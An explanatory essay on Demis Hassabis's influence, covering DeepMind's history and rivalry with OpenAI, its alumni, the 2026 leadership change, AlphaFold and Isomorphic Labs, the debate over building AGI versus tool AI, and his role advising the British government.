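# Demis Hassabis's influence on AI research, AI policy and the safety debate

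## Hassabis's career, and how DeepMind shaped other AI companies

Sir Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher and entrepreneur who co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. He ran it from 2010 until August 2026 and now chairs it under its new name, Google DeepMind. He is also chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and head of the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs.

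Hassabis was born in London in 1976 and reached master standard at chess at thirteen. At seventeen he co-designed the video game *Theme Park*, which sold several million copies. After a computer science degree at Cambridge he set up a studio, Elixir. Its most ambitious game, a simulation of a country's politics, came out late and much cut down, and the studio closed in 2005. He then did a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where his research showed that people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus also had trouble imagining new experiences.

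Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg, a fellow researcher, and Mustafa Suleyman, whom he knew through family. Google bought it for $650 million in 2014. In 2023, after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT caught Google off guard, Google merged DeepMind with its other AI lab, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. The next year he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with his colleague John Jumper for AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

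DeepMind's aim from the start was artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Its preferred method was reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, usually in a game or a simulator, gets a reward signal when the action helps, and learns what works over a great many tries. Scaling is a different approach, based on the belief that models improve mainly through more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

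Strictly, Hassabis's personal influence covers only what would probably have happened differently without him. A good part of DeepMind's record does not meet that standard, because other people did the work, Google paid for it, and competitors were often close behind. But DeepMind as a lab clearly changed other AI companies by setting an example, provoking rivals, and training people who later left.

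### Atari, Go and the missed bet on scaling

AGI was a fringe ambition in 2010. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet the investor Peter Thiel, planned to catch his interest with chess, and raised about $2.25 million. By December 2013, DeepMind had a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. A neural network estimated how many points each joystick move would eventually bring. The program mostly picked the move with the highest estimate, then used the outcome to correct that estimate. The same method worked for Breakout and Space Invaders without anyone programming in the rules of either game. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, saw a demonstration and wanted to buy the company.

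AlphaGo reached a far bigger audience when some 200 million people watched it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. Most researchers had thought such a win was ten years off. In the second game, expert commentators took AlphaGo's 37th move for a blunder, but it turned out to be a key to the win. Believers in reinforcement learning still cite the move because a system that learns only from human approval might never have found it, since human judges would have marked it down (Kahn 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*).

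This clearly made AGI research respectable for some people. An employee of a Chinese AI lab concedes in 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site, that Chinese labs are following a path DeepMind opened and that much of their work imitates it. OpenAI's early programme also looked a lot like DeepMind's. In a June 2017 update, which OpenAI later released in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever called self-play (a program improving by competing against copies of itself) a key path to AGI and reported progress on the video game Dota 2.

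It is harder to credit DeepMind with the money that companies spent on neural-network researchers. In the autumn of 2012, a year before the Atari demonstration, Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto published their breakthrough in image recognition and put themselves up for auction. Metz and colleagues recount that the Chinese company Baidu had opened with $12 million, DeepMind dropped out early, and Google won at $44 million. Large companies were already paying extraordinary sums for such researchers and would have gone on doing so without DeepMind. DeepMind's narrower contribution was to show that a company could name AGI as its goal and still produce results that outsiders could check. The choice to test its systems on games seems to have been Hassabis's own, given his background.

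Around 2019, researchers were working out scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors fall predictably as its size, data and computing power grow. Scaling up models came to dominate the field, but DeepMind underrated the method and fell behind for a while, according to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about *The Infinity Machine* (2026), the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. The post attributes the mistake to a preference for science over engineering, and quotes Mallaby's report that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". *Book Review*, a harsher review of the biography on the blog Millicosm, argues that Hassabis had no interest in language models and spread his researchers over weather prediction, theorem-proving and other speculative projects that have not succeeded.

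This is partly right, but the error was probably less personal than it sounds. OpenAI did not believe in scale at first either. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, who had co-founded and funded OpenAI, that large clusters of computers help but "play a less important role" than ideas. By July 2017 Sutskever was writing that no amount of cleverness would produce AGI on computers that were too slow. By its own account, OpenAI changed its mind because of its Dota project, which was very much in DeepMind's style.

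DeepMind may also have had less hardware for scaling than Google's wealth suggests. In the same July email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, while DeepMind allotted fifty to each researcher and had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo. If this competitor's guess is roughly right, Google's internal rationing explains part of what critics attribute to Hassabis's taste. DeepMind did study scaling, and its 2022 Chinchilla work measured how to split a computing budget between a bigger model and more training data. Google Brain, which Hassabis did not run at the time, had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, but it didn't release a product like ChatGPT before OpenAI did either. Hassabis's preferences very likely kept some excellent people off language models for several years,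 but they can't explain all of Google's delay.

### OpenAI as a reaction to DeepMind

Hassabis had met Musk in about 2012, through Thiel's investment fund, and arranged a tour of the SpaceX rocket factory. Over lunch Musk described his plan to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Metz and colleagues report that Musk had not thought of that, and that he soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

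The investment did not keep DeepMind independent. According to 虎嗅网, the lab raised $25 million in 2013, more than half of it from a representative of the Hong Kong magnate Li Ka-shing, but that was little compared with what Google had just paid for three people. Thiel had lost his enthusiasm, and Hassabis disliked fundraising. Musk had boasted of his stake to Page, which may have helped make DeepMind an acquisition target for Google. When Musk tried to buy the lab in early 2014, Hassabis turned him down. According to the LessWrong review, this was mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power, while it was doubtful that Musk could raise the money. Facebook offered the founders more than Google did but would not accept their safety conditions.

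The deal gave DeepMind an oversight board, which included Musk and first met at SpaceX on 14 August 2015. OpenAI was announced that December. In Mallaby's account, Musk and another guest, the investor Reid Hoffman, listened to DeepMind's plans at the meeting and then used them to double-cross Hassabis, who was furious.

Emails released in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, compiled in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, do not fit that sequence. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. On 24 June Altman sent an outline proposing an initial team of seven to ten researchers, a foundation to own the technology, and a five-person governing group that would include Musk.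 Musk replied "Agree on all" that night, seven weeks before the SpaceX meeting.

So the meeting cannot have given Musk the idea, which also predates his quarrel with Page at a birthday party in July 2015. Page called Musk a "speciesist" there for favouring humans over machines. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at the start of the story, and Musk described it again to jurors in 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The dates do strengthen the charge of bad faith, however, because Musk had already agreed to help set up a competitor when he took his seat on DeepMind's oversight board. It is not known whether he used anything he heard there, and the compilation has no emails between late June and late November.

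The dates also cast some doubt on Musk's account. The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million* quotes his testimony that he came up with the idea for OpenAI. The earliest written proposal in the archive is Altman's, though the two men may have talked before then. The court never settled whose idea it was, because the jury found unanimously in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026).

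Altman named only Google in his first email, but Musk's fear focused more on Hassabis himself. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," Musk wrote in February 2016, complaining of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* highlights a later message in which Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman described Musk as worried that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship".

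DeepMind responded to OpenAI's launch by competing for its staff. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" and had been cornering people at the field's main conference. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore all other offers.

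Without Hassabis, Altman might well have founded a laboratory to compete with Google, which would still have had Google Brain, but Musk would have been less likely to back it with the same money and urgency. Hassabis had alarmed Musk about superintelligence and then refused to sell DeepMind to him, and Musk came to see Hassabis himself as the danger. Prompting Musk to back OpenAI is probably the largest effect Hassabis has had on other companies, though he never wanted it. According to Mallaby, he had hoped to gather the best developers into a single team that could build AGI carefully. OpenAI's founding ended that hope, and in 2021 about fifteen of OpenAI's own researchers left over its commercial turn and founded Anthropic. Musk has likewise said that the attempt to offset Google ended up speeding up the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge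 Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

### Where DeepMind's people went

Suleyman left Google in 2022. Microsoft hired him in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business, and two years later moved him to work on its own models and on superintelligence. Nando de Freitas, who spent more than a decade at DeepMind, also went to Microsoft, where he became a vice president, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024). Arthur Mensch, a former DeepMind researcher, co-founded the French company Mistral, which builds frontier models and has raised $3.1 billion.

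David Silver is the alumnus with the closest tie to Hassabis. The two met at Cambridge and worked together at Elixir, and Silver later led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, including AlphaGo. He left in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that wants to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human writing. In April it raised $1.1 billion, a European record for a first ("seed") round. Sovereign AI (2026), the British government's AI investment arm, invested alongside the state-owned British Business Bank. It offers the companies it backs access to national supercomputers and help with visas. Hassabis's personal influence is plausible here, because he drew Silver into both Elixir and DeepMind, and the new company is betting on reinforcement learning, the method DeepMind championed before language models became dominant.

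Evertrace, a firm that sells data on company founders to investors, searched public sources such as the British company register, patents and research grants, and found 112 DeepMind alumni who had founded a company or seemed to be about to. Seventy were in the United States and 28 in the United Kingdom. "It's compounding into a founder factory," Evertrace's co-founder told Tech.eu for its article *DeepMind alumni start dozens of European startups in last 18 months*.

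Only 38 of the 112 had started a company. The other 74 had moved into "stealth" roles, a label for unannounced work, and Tech.eu did not establish that each was a new business. The examples include three former interns, a consultant and someone who had held a DeepMind scholarship. Tech.eu gives the period as eighteen months, while Chandler (2026), in *UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni*, gives twelve and treats all 112 as launched. Chandler also puts the funding of DeepMind's European offshoots at over $5 billion, but that total includes Mistral, two of whose three founders came from Meta, and Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis runs.

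Even a perfect count of former DeepMind staff who founded companies would overstate Hassabis's effect. DeepMind hired people who were already likely to found companies, and investors in 2025 and 2026 were eager to fund anyone who had worked at a frontier lab. Since the 2023 merger, "ex-DeepMind" also includes engineers from Google Brain and the Gemini product teams, many of whom may have had little contact with Hassabis. Isolating DeepMind's effect would require the founding rate among comparable researchers at a company such as Meta or OpenAI, which neither article gives.

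The lab's safety researchers are a much smaller group, but perhaps a more consequential one. Legg had worried about the dangers of AGI before DeepMind existed, and in the mid-2010s he built up a safety team there. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and other researchers from that team and OpenAI published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which described a way to train programs on goals that are hard to write down as a score. People watched pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and picked the better one. A second network learned to predict their choices, and the program then trained to behave in ways the network predicted people would prefer. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and it became a standard step in turning them into usable assistants, including ChatGPT.

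Two competing labs wrote that paper together less than two years after the hiring fight of December 2015. At DeepMind, Legg and Leike deserve more of the credit than Hassabis, who contributed by running a company in which such a team could exist. Legg has stayed at DeepMind, but Leike went to OpenAI in 2021 and to Anthropic in 2024, where he joined his co-authors Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had helped found the company. Geoffrey Irving, another senior DeepMind safety researcher, became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. In the latest well-known departure, Alex Turner resigned in June 2026, after more than two years on the safety team, in protest at Google's contract with the Pentagon (Nolan 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*).

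### The departures of 2026 and the change at the top

In a single week that same month, John Jumper left for Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, co-lead of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Two more AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic. The reasons employees gave Nolan were aggressive poaching, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich on shares in labs that were about to go public.

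On 5 August Google announced that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was also leaving after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le went with Dean, and that Alphabet is a founding investor. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) called the changes the biggest upheaval among AI executives since OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023. Not all of them bear on Hassabis, since Dean, Le and Shazeer had made their names at Google or Google Brain, outside his lab. Jumper, however, had done his prize-winning work under him.

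Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer and a colleague of Hassabis for thirteen years, took over as a senior vice president rather than chief executive, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis present the change as Hassabis's choice. Hassabis wrote to staff that AGI was close and that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture" and more time for Isomorphic. Pichai wrote that they had long been discussing such a role.

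Three DeepMind engineers who spoke anonymously to Nolan saw it differently. They thought the missing chief executive meant that Google was absorbing the lab and moving power from London to its headquarters in Mountain View, California. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and another said that Google had been shifting reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. They also said that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, which they blamed on a failure to prioritize coding in 2025, and that people were burning out on sixty-hour weeks. One said he had never seen Hassabis walk around the office where the Gemini team worked. Google denied that power was moving to California, said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy, and described Hassabis as present and frequently in the London office.

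The two accounts overlap more than they first appear to. Pichai's memo mentions that Hassabis "has been spending a lot of his time engaging externally", and Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu had been in charge of the Gemini models "for a while". Outside reporting also supports the claim about reporting lines. Fourteen months earlier, Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) had reported that Kavukcuoglu was becoming Google's chief AI architect and would answer directly to Pichai. Google had therefore begun to bypass Hassabis on its main AI products well before the missed deadlines of 2026. Three engineers on the Gemini side would not necessarily know whether he minded.

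Their description of a lab falling behind also dates from August. In late October, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked a version of Gemini 4 first on its overall index, when that version was open only to selected users. Google had said in the summer, before the handover, that it was already training Gemini 4.

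## The plan to "solve intelligence" and the scientific case for building AGI

Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind but kept Isomorphic Labs, which fits what he has said AI is for since 2010. Back then he was taking a two-line business plan to British venture capitalists, which he recalled at Stanford in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." The plan confused the investors. By step one he meant building AGI, and by "everything else" he mainly meant the big questions of science and medicine.

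Under this plan, intelligence is a single problem that someone can solve once, and the solution can then be applied anywhere. Cures and clean energy come in the second step, so anyone who wants them has a reason to want AGI first. Neither idea is obvious. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a Google colleague, Hassabis grants that no practical system can be the best at every task, because time, memory and data are limited. At Stanford he added that even after the technology works, people will still have to decide how to share the benefits and what to live for. These questions make up much of the "everything else" that AGI is meant to solve.

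The case for AGI is roughly that science's open problems are too many and too complex for the experts available, and that general learning systems can supply the missing intelligence. The argument treats AlphaFold as proof that this works, and concludes that the gains are large enough to justify building AGI despite its dangers. Hassabis doesn't present this as a formal argument, but he has made each of these points, and AlphaFold is his most frequent example.

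### What AlphaFold does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape within milliseconds. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs will bind to it. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take years. Testing every possible shape on a computer is infeasible, since Hassabis (2024) estimated in his Nobel lecture that a typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes.

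AlphaFold predicts the position of each atom in a protein from its sequence of amino acids. The 2020 version, AlphaFold 2, first looks up similar sequences from other species. If two places in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to make up for a change in the other. The network combines these clues with what it learned from about 170,000 structures already solved in laboratories. It works out which parts of the chain lie close together and converts that into a three-dimensional structure. It also rates its confidence in each part, so biologists can see which parts of the prediction are more reliable.

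The evidence that this works is unusually good. In CASP, a protein structure prediction competition that began in 1994, competitors receive only the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the share of amino acids that a prediction puts in the right place. A score of about 90 is considered comparable to experimental results. The first AlphaFold won in 2018 with a median of 58.9 on the hardest proteins, compared with 52.5 for the runner-up. Two years later, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall.

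DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 and hundreds of thousands of predicted structures in July 2021. A year later it had released about 200 million, covering nearly every known protein, in a free database run with the European Bioinformatics Institute. Jumper led the team that built the program, while Hassabis chose the problem, which a friend had talked about obsessively in the pub at Cambridge, and pushed to give the results away. Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize, and the other half went to David Baker, an American biochemist, for designing new proteins.

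AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins whose sequences biologists already have. *DeepMind delusion* (2026), The Critic's review of Mallaby's biography, states that the "number of proteins discovered by AlphaFold is so far zero", which is true but beside the point. A fairer complaint is that AlphaFold gives the final shape without explaining how the chain gets there, and that its predictions still need testing. Even Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), whose study in *AI in Science* is largely favourable, write that this type of AI "does not generate new scientific knowledge". They see it as an engineering solution that changes which questions researchers take up.

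### What changed in biology

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson traced AlphaFold's influence through five million papers, patents and protein structures. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% above the baseline for structural biology, but published only 2.5% more papers. Google DeepMind (2025) advertised the larger effect, as an increase of "over 40%", and called the analysis independent. DeepMind had supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the methods and the report. A bigger problem is that productive groups may simply adopt new tools sooner. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce this bias, but they admit that they can't rule it out.

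In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared proteins that gained a structure when AlphaFold's predictions arrived practically overnight in July 2021 with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group grew by 15 to 40% relative to the second. The field as a whole, however, kept producing experimental structures at almost the same rate. Biologists were using AlphaFold's predictions as starting points for interpreting X-ray data, and by the end of 2024 they did so for more than half of the new structures that had no solved relative, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026).

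The two studies don't strictly conflict. Papers linked to AlphaFold made up 16% of Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's sample, and a 45% gain in a sixth of the field would raise the total by only about 7%, which is easy to miss. But Hill and Stein's design is more convincing on cause and effect, and they found a real shift towards neglected proteins, with little sign that structural biology as a whole has sped up.

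They also found no sign so far that early drug development has moved to those proteins. They say this is because biologists first have to show that a protein matters in some disease, and a predicted shape isn't enough to show that.

### Isomorphic Labs and the drugs

Hassabis set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to use protein structures to develop medicines. A drug usually works by binding to a protein, so designers need to know how the two fit together and how tightly they bind. AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts how they fit together. Isomorphic's own software, IsoDDE, also estimates how tightly they bind, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The company says that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of protein and drug structures.

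By mid-November 2026 Isomorphic had still not announced a human trial. Hassabis had said at Davos in January 2025 that he expected an AI-designed drug in trials by the end of that year. By February 2026 the hope was for the end of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In October, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reported that Isomorphic still planned to file its first application and begin its first trial by the end of the year. On 17 November the company raised $5 billion, bringing its total to $7.7 billion. Its announcement reported positive preclinical results, and Hassabis said in it that the money would help drive the first programmes "towards clinical trials" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

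Most drug candidates fail in clinical trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) puts the usual pass rates at about 70% for Phase 1, 33% for Phase 2 and 25 to 30% for Phase 3, so about 6% of candidates get through all three. Better-designed molecules should do better, but as of October 2026 no drug discovered or designed with AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

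In September 2025 Hassabis told Bloomberg Television that he would like drug discovery to take months instead of years within "the next couple of years" (*DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months*, 2025). That goal excludes clinical trials, which he concedes are the harder bottleneck. Hvylya quotes him as saying that the real revolution will come once regulators have seen perhaps a dozen AI drugs go through the whole process, which implies that the first dozen will move at roughly the old speed.

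Emilia Javorsky, a physician and researcher, argues in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back cancer research more than a lack of intelligence does. If she is right, the claim that science is short of intelligence is weakest in the field where Hassabis promises the most.

### The case for stopping at tools

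Even if AlphaFold is as important as Hassabis thinks, it only predicts the shapes of molecules. It can't make plans, write code or persuade people. Its success looks like a reason to build more systems like it, but it's hard to see why it should be a reason to build AGI.

Some opponents of AGI have turned this into a policy proposal. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, told a Lisbon audience in November 2024 that "tool AI" could give people an inspiring future without AGI, which he called "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", as Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reported. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who founded the institute with Tegmark and others, gives a fuller version in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. Aguirre would rule out only systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high capability. Developers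 could still build systems with one or two of those properties, though some would need strict controls. He argues that there is no need for an artificial physicist, because human physicists would do more with better tools. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer this way and calls that "a real cost". But people who wait can still build AGI later, when someone knows how to do it safely, while they may not get a second try if they hurry and lose control of it.

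Hassabis answers that AlphaFold came out of a lab that was trying to build AGI. AlphaGo had learned which moves were worth considering, so it could search a tiny part of an enormous space, and his team applied the same idea to proteins. In Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, he said that "the end goal was to develop things like AlphaFold". This is a fair argument for research into general methods, but a lab could do that research without going on to build AGI.

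He also thinks that narrow tools will run out of suitable problems. In the conversation with Manyika, he looks for three things in a problem: a huge space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein folding had all three, thanks to decades of public experiments, but much of medicine doesn't. Somebody also has to find the problems. "Asking the right question is the hardest part of science," Hassabis says, and a narrow tool can't do it.

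At Stanford, however, he accepted most of his critics' argument. He said that with a magic wand, he would have built AGI slowly in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory. It might have arrived ten years later, but nobody would have had to wait for the benefits, because researchers would have developed specialised systems along the way, "more AlphaFolds", to cure diseases. Under that plan, curing diseases is not a reason to rush towards AGI. He says this changed when chatbots made the technology commercially important and set off the race.

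The two sides agree more than they seem to about where the first cures could come from, but they differ over whether AGI can be a tool. Hassabis wants to build the first AGI systems as "intelligent tools" and leave the question of conscious machines for later. Aguirre doesn't think a system so general and autonomous would stay under anyone's control. AlphaFold is neither general nor autonomous, so it can't settle this disagreement, and the scientific case for AGI fails as an argument from AlphaFold.

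### General models that do science

General models have since started to do science themselves, which gives Hassabis better evidence than AlphaFold. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

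This is about as strong as evidence gets that a general system can supply scientific intelligence, but it isn't the creativity that Hassabis demands of AGI. In the conversation with Manyika, months before the proof, he named the Riemann hypothesis as the kind of conjecture a machine should be able to come up with. He also told Big Technology that finding a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one. He set this standard before the proof, so he can't fairly be accused of raising it in response.

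Mathematics is also a special case, because the work is nearly all thinking and a computer can check the result. The results in biology are less clear-cut. On 24 November OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, in which its general models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. That is impressive for models not built for biology, but binding is an early step, and a molecule that binds may still be toxic or useless as a drug. Specialised models also helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Hassabis had described much the same division of labour in January 2025, when he told Semafor that biology still needed "more specialized systems on top of the general-purpose algorithms".

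Tegmark and Aguirre can point out that neither result required AGI and that people chose the problems. But a model that outpaces a professional mathematician on the Riemann hypothesis isn't narrow in any useful sense, and its research abilities are hard to confine to research. The line between a tool and the kind of system they want to prevent now falls somewhere among the products on sale. This supports Hassabis's claim about what general systems can do, but a proof about prime numbers doesn't show whether the benefits are worth the risks.

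### Who else makes the argument

OpenAI didn't start out with the scientific case for AGI. In the outline Altman sent Musk in June 2015, the mission was to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". By February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman was promising abundance and new scientific knowledge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put biology at the centre of *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, the month of Hassabis's Nobel Prize. He predicted that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in the field into five to ten.

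AlphaFold very likely made such promises easier to believe, but the dates don't prove that Altman or Amodei took them from Hassabis. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, and all three could have got the idea from him. Suleyman is a better-documented link, since he co-founded DeepMind on the two-step plan. When he announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft in November 2025, he too promised advances in medicine and clean energy. But he prefers systems built for particular fields, which is closer to Aguirre's position than to DeepMind's original plan.

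Governments have mostly embraced AI for science without adopting the goal of AGI. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for research, called the Genesis Mission. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic joined the next month. That December Britain signed a partnership with DeepMind that included an automated laboratory for materials science, and the government's Sovereign AI Fund is among Isomorphic's investors. Hassabis's argument probably helped bring about these arrangements, though its influence is more likely in London than in Washington, where competition with China was reason enough.

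Critics worry that the promised benefits of AGI serve as an excuse for not restraining AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that talk of AGI makes AI's advance seem inevitable and gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" about the harms of existing systems. The Center for Humane Technology describes a moral form of this excuse, in which anyone who wants to slow AI down is letting cancer patients die. Hassabis can't consistently make that argument, because he has said he would have accepted a ten-year delay himself.

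### Abundance, the galaxy and the date of AGI

Hassabis's own promises extend well beyond protein structures. A 2025 TIME profile reported his view that AGI would end all human diseases and make energy free and carbon-free. The same year he told WIRED, as quoted by NDTV, that if everything goes well, people will "travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy", and that this "will begin to happen in 2030". The headline of Burleigh (2025), *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, shortened this to colonising the galaxy in 2030, and Futurism's *Galaxy Brain* made fun of it. Even a beginning in 2030 is implausible, because the nearest star after the Sun is more than four light years away. When he later spoke at Stanford, he allowed ten, twenty or thirty years for travel to the stars.

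AI has not yet cured a disease or made energy free, and Hassabis seems to feel the gap between these hopes and the results. He said at Stanford that there should be twenty AlphaFolds, and that the industry has to "stop talking in the hypothetical about curing cancer and actually cure cancer".

Even so, his predicted date for AGI has been moving closer. In 2025 he gave a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years, according to Futurism. In May 2026 he told Axios it could come in four years or sooner, and told the Stanford students he expected it around 2030, give or take a year. His latest forecast, from October 2026, is two to three years, or late 2028 to 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in a Wall Street Journal profile summarised by Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. 澎湃新闻 gives Isomorphic's progress as one of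 his reasons, but that would be odd evidence because none of its drugs had reached a patient.

The forecast is bolder than it sounds because his definition of AGI is demanding. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in about 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In the conversation with Manyika, he said that current systems clearly couldn't, and that for "the next decade or so" human experts would supply the hypotheses and AI would be a tool to help them. That is hard to reconcile with AGI by 2029, since a machine that met his definition could supply the hypotheses itself. Perhaps he changed his mind during 2026, as the progress in mathematics would justify, or perhaps he expects scientists to keep treating AGI as a tool for some years after it can work without them.

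## His part in British and international AI policy

If AGI arrives by 2029, governments have very little time to prepare. Hassabis has had unusually good access to British ministers for about a decade, and in 2026 he also pressed for a new AI watchdog in Washington. His effect on policy is hard to judge because other people were usually asking for the same things, and some of them were responsible for carrying them out.

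### Advising the British government

Hassabis's first official post, on the National Infrastructure Commission, had little to do with AI. The commission advises ministers on long-term needs such as transport and energy, and he later resigned from it, according to its notice *Dr Demis Hassabis's resignation as Commissioner*. In June 2018 he became an adviser to the new Office for Artificial Intelligence. He was to advise on how Britain could take advantage of the technology's growth, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *DeepMind co-founder among experts to advise Government on using AI* (2018). In its announcement, *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*, the government also appointed the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub to chair an AI Council and the computer scientist Wendy Hall to promote AI skills.

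In March 2020 the government's chief scientific adviser invited Hassabis to a meeting of SAGE, the committee of scientists advising on the pandemic. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he went once, in a personal capacity, and urged the government to learn from data from countries further ahead, such as Italy and South Korea.

His current role is vaguer. Nineteen days after Labour won the July 2024 election, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, met Hassabis for 25 minutes. The investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale obtained documents about the meeting for its article *"Shocking" scale of Big Tech's influence over Labour*. They show that Hassabis agreed to act as a "sense check" from industry on the government's work on AI opportunities, legislation and safety. The two men also discussed AI in health care, where DeepMind's use of NHS patient records had once caused controversy.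 The following January, Keir Starmer announced in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) that Hassabis was "providing his expertise to the government as well". Democracy for Sale calls this a formal advisory role, but Starmer gave it no title, term or salary. The press release, which the fusion agency UKAEA reproduced, added only that the expertise would help Britain seize the opportunities of AI.

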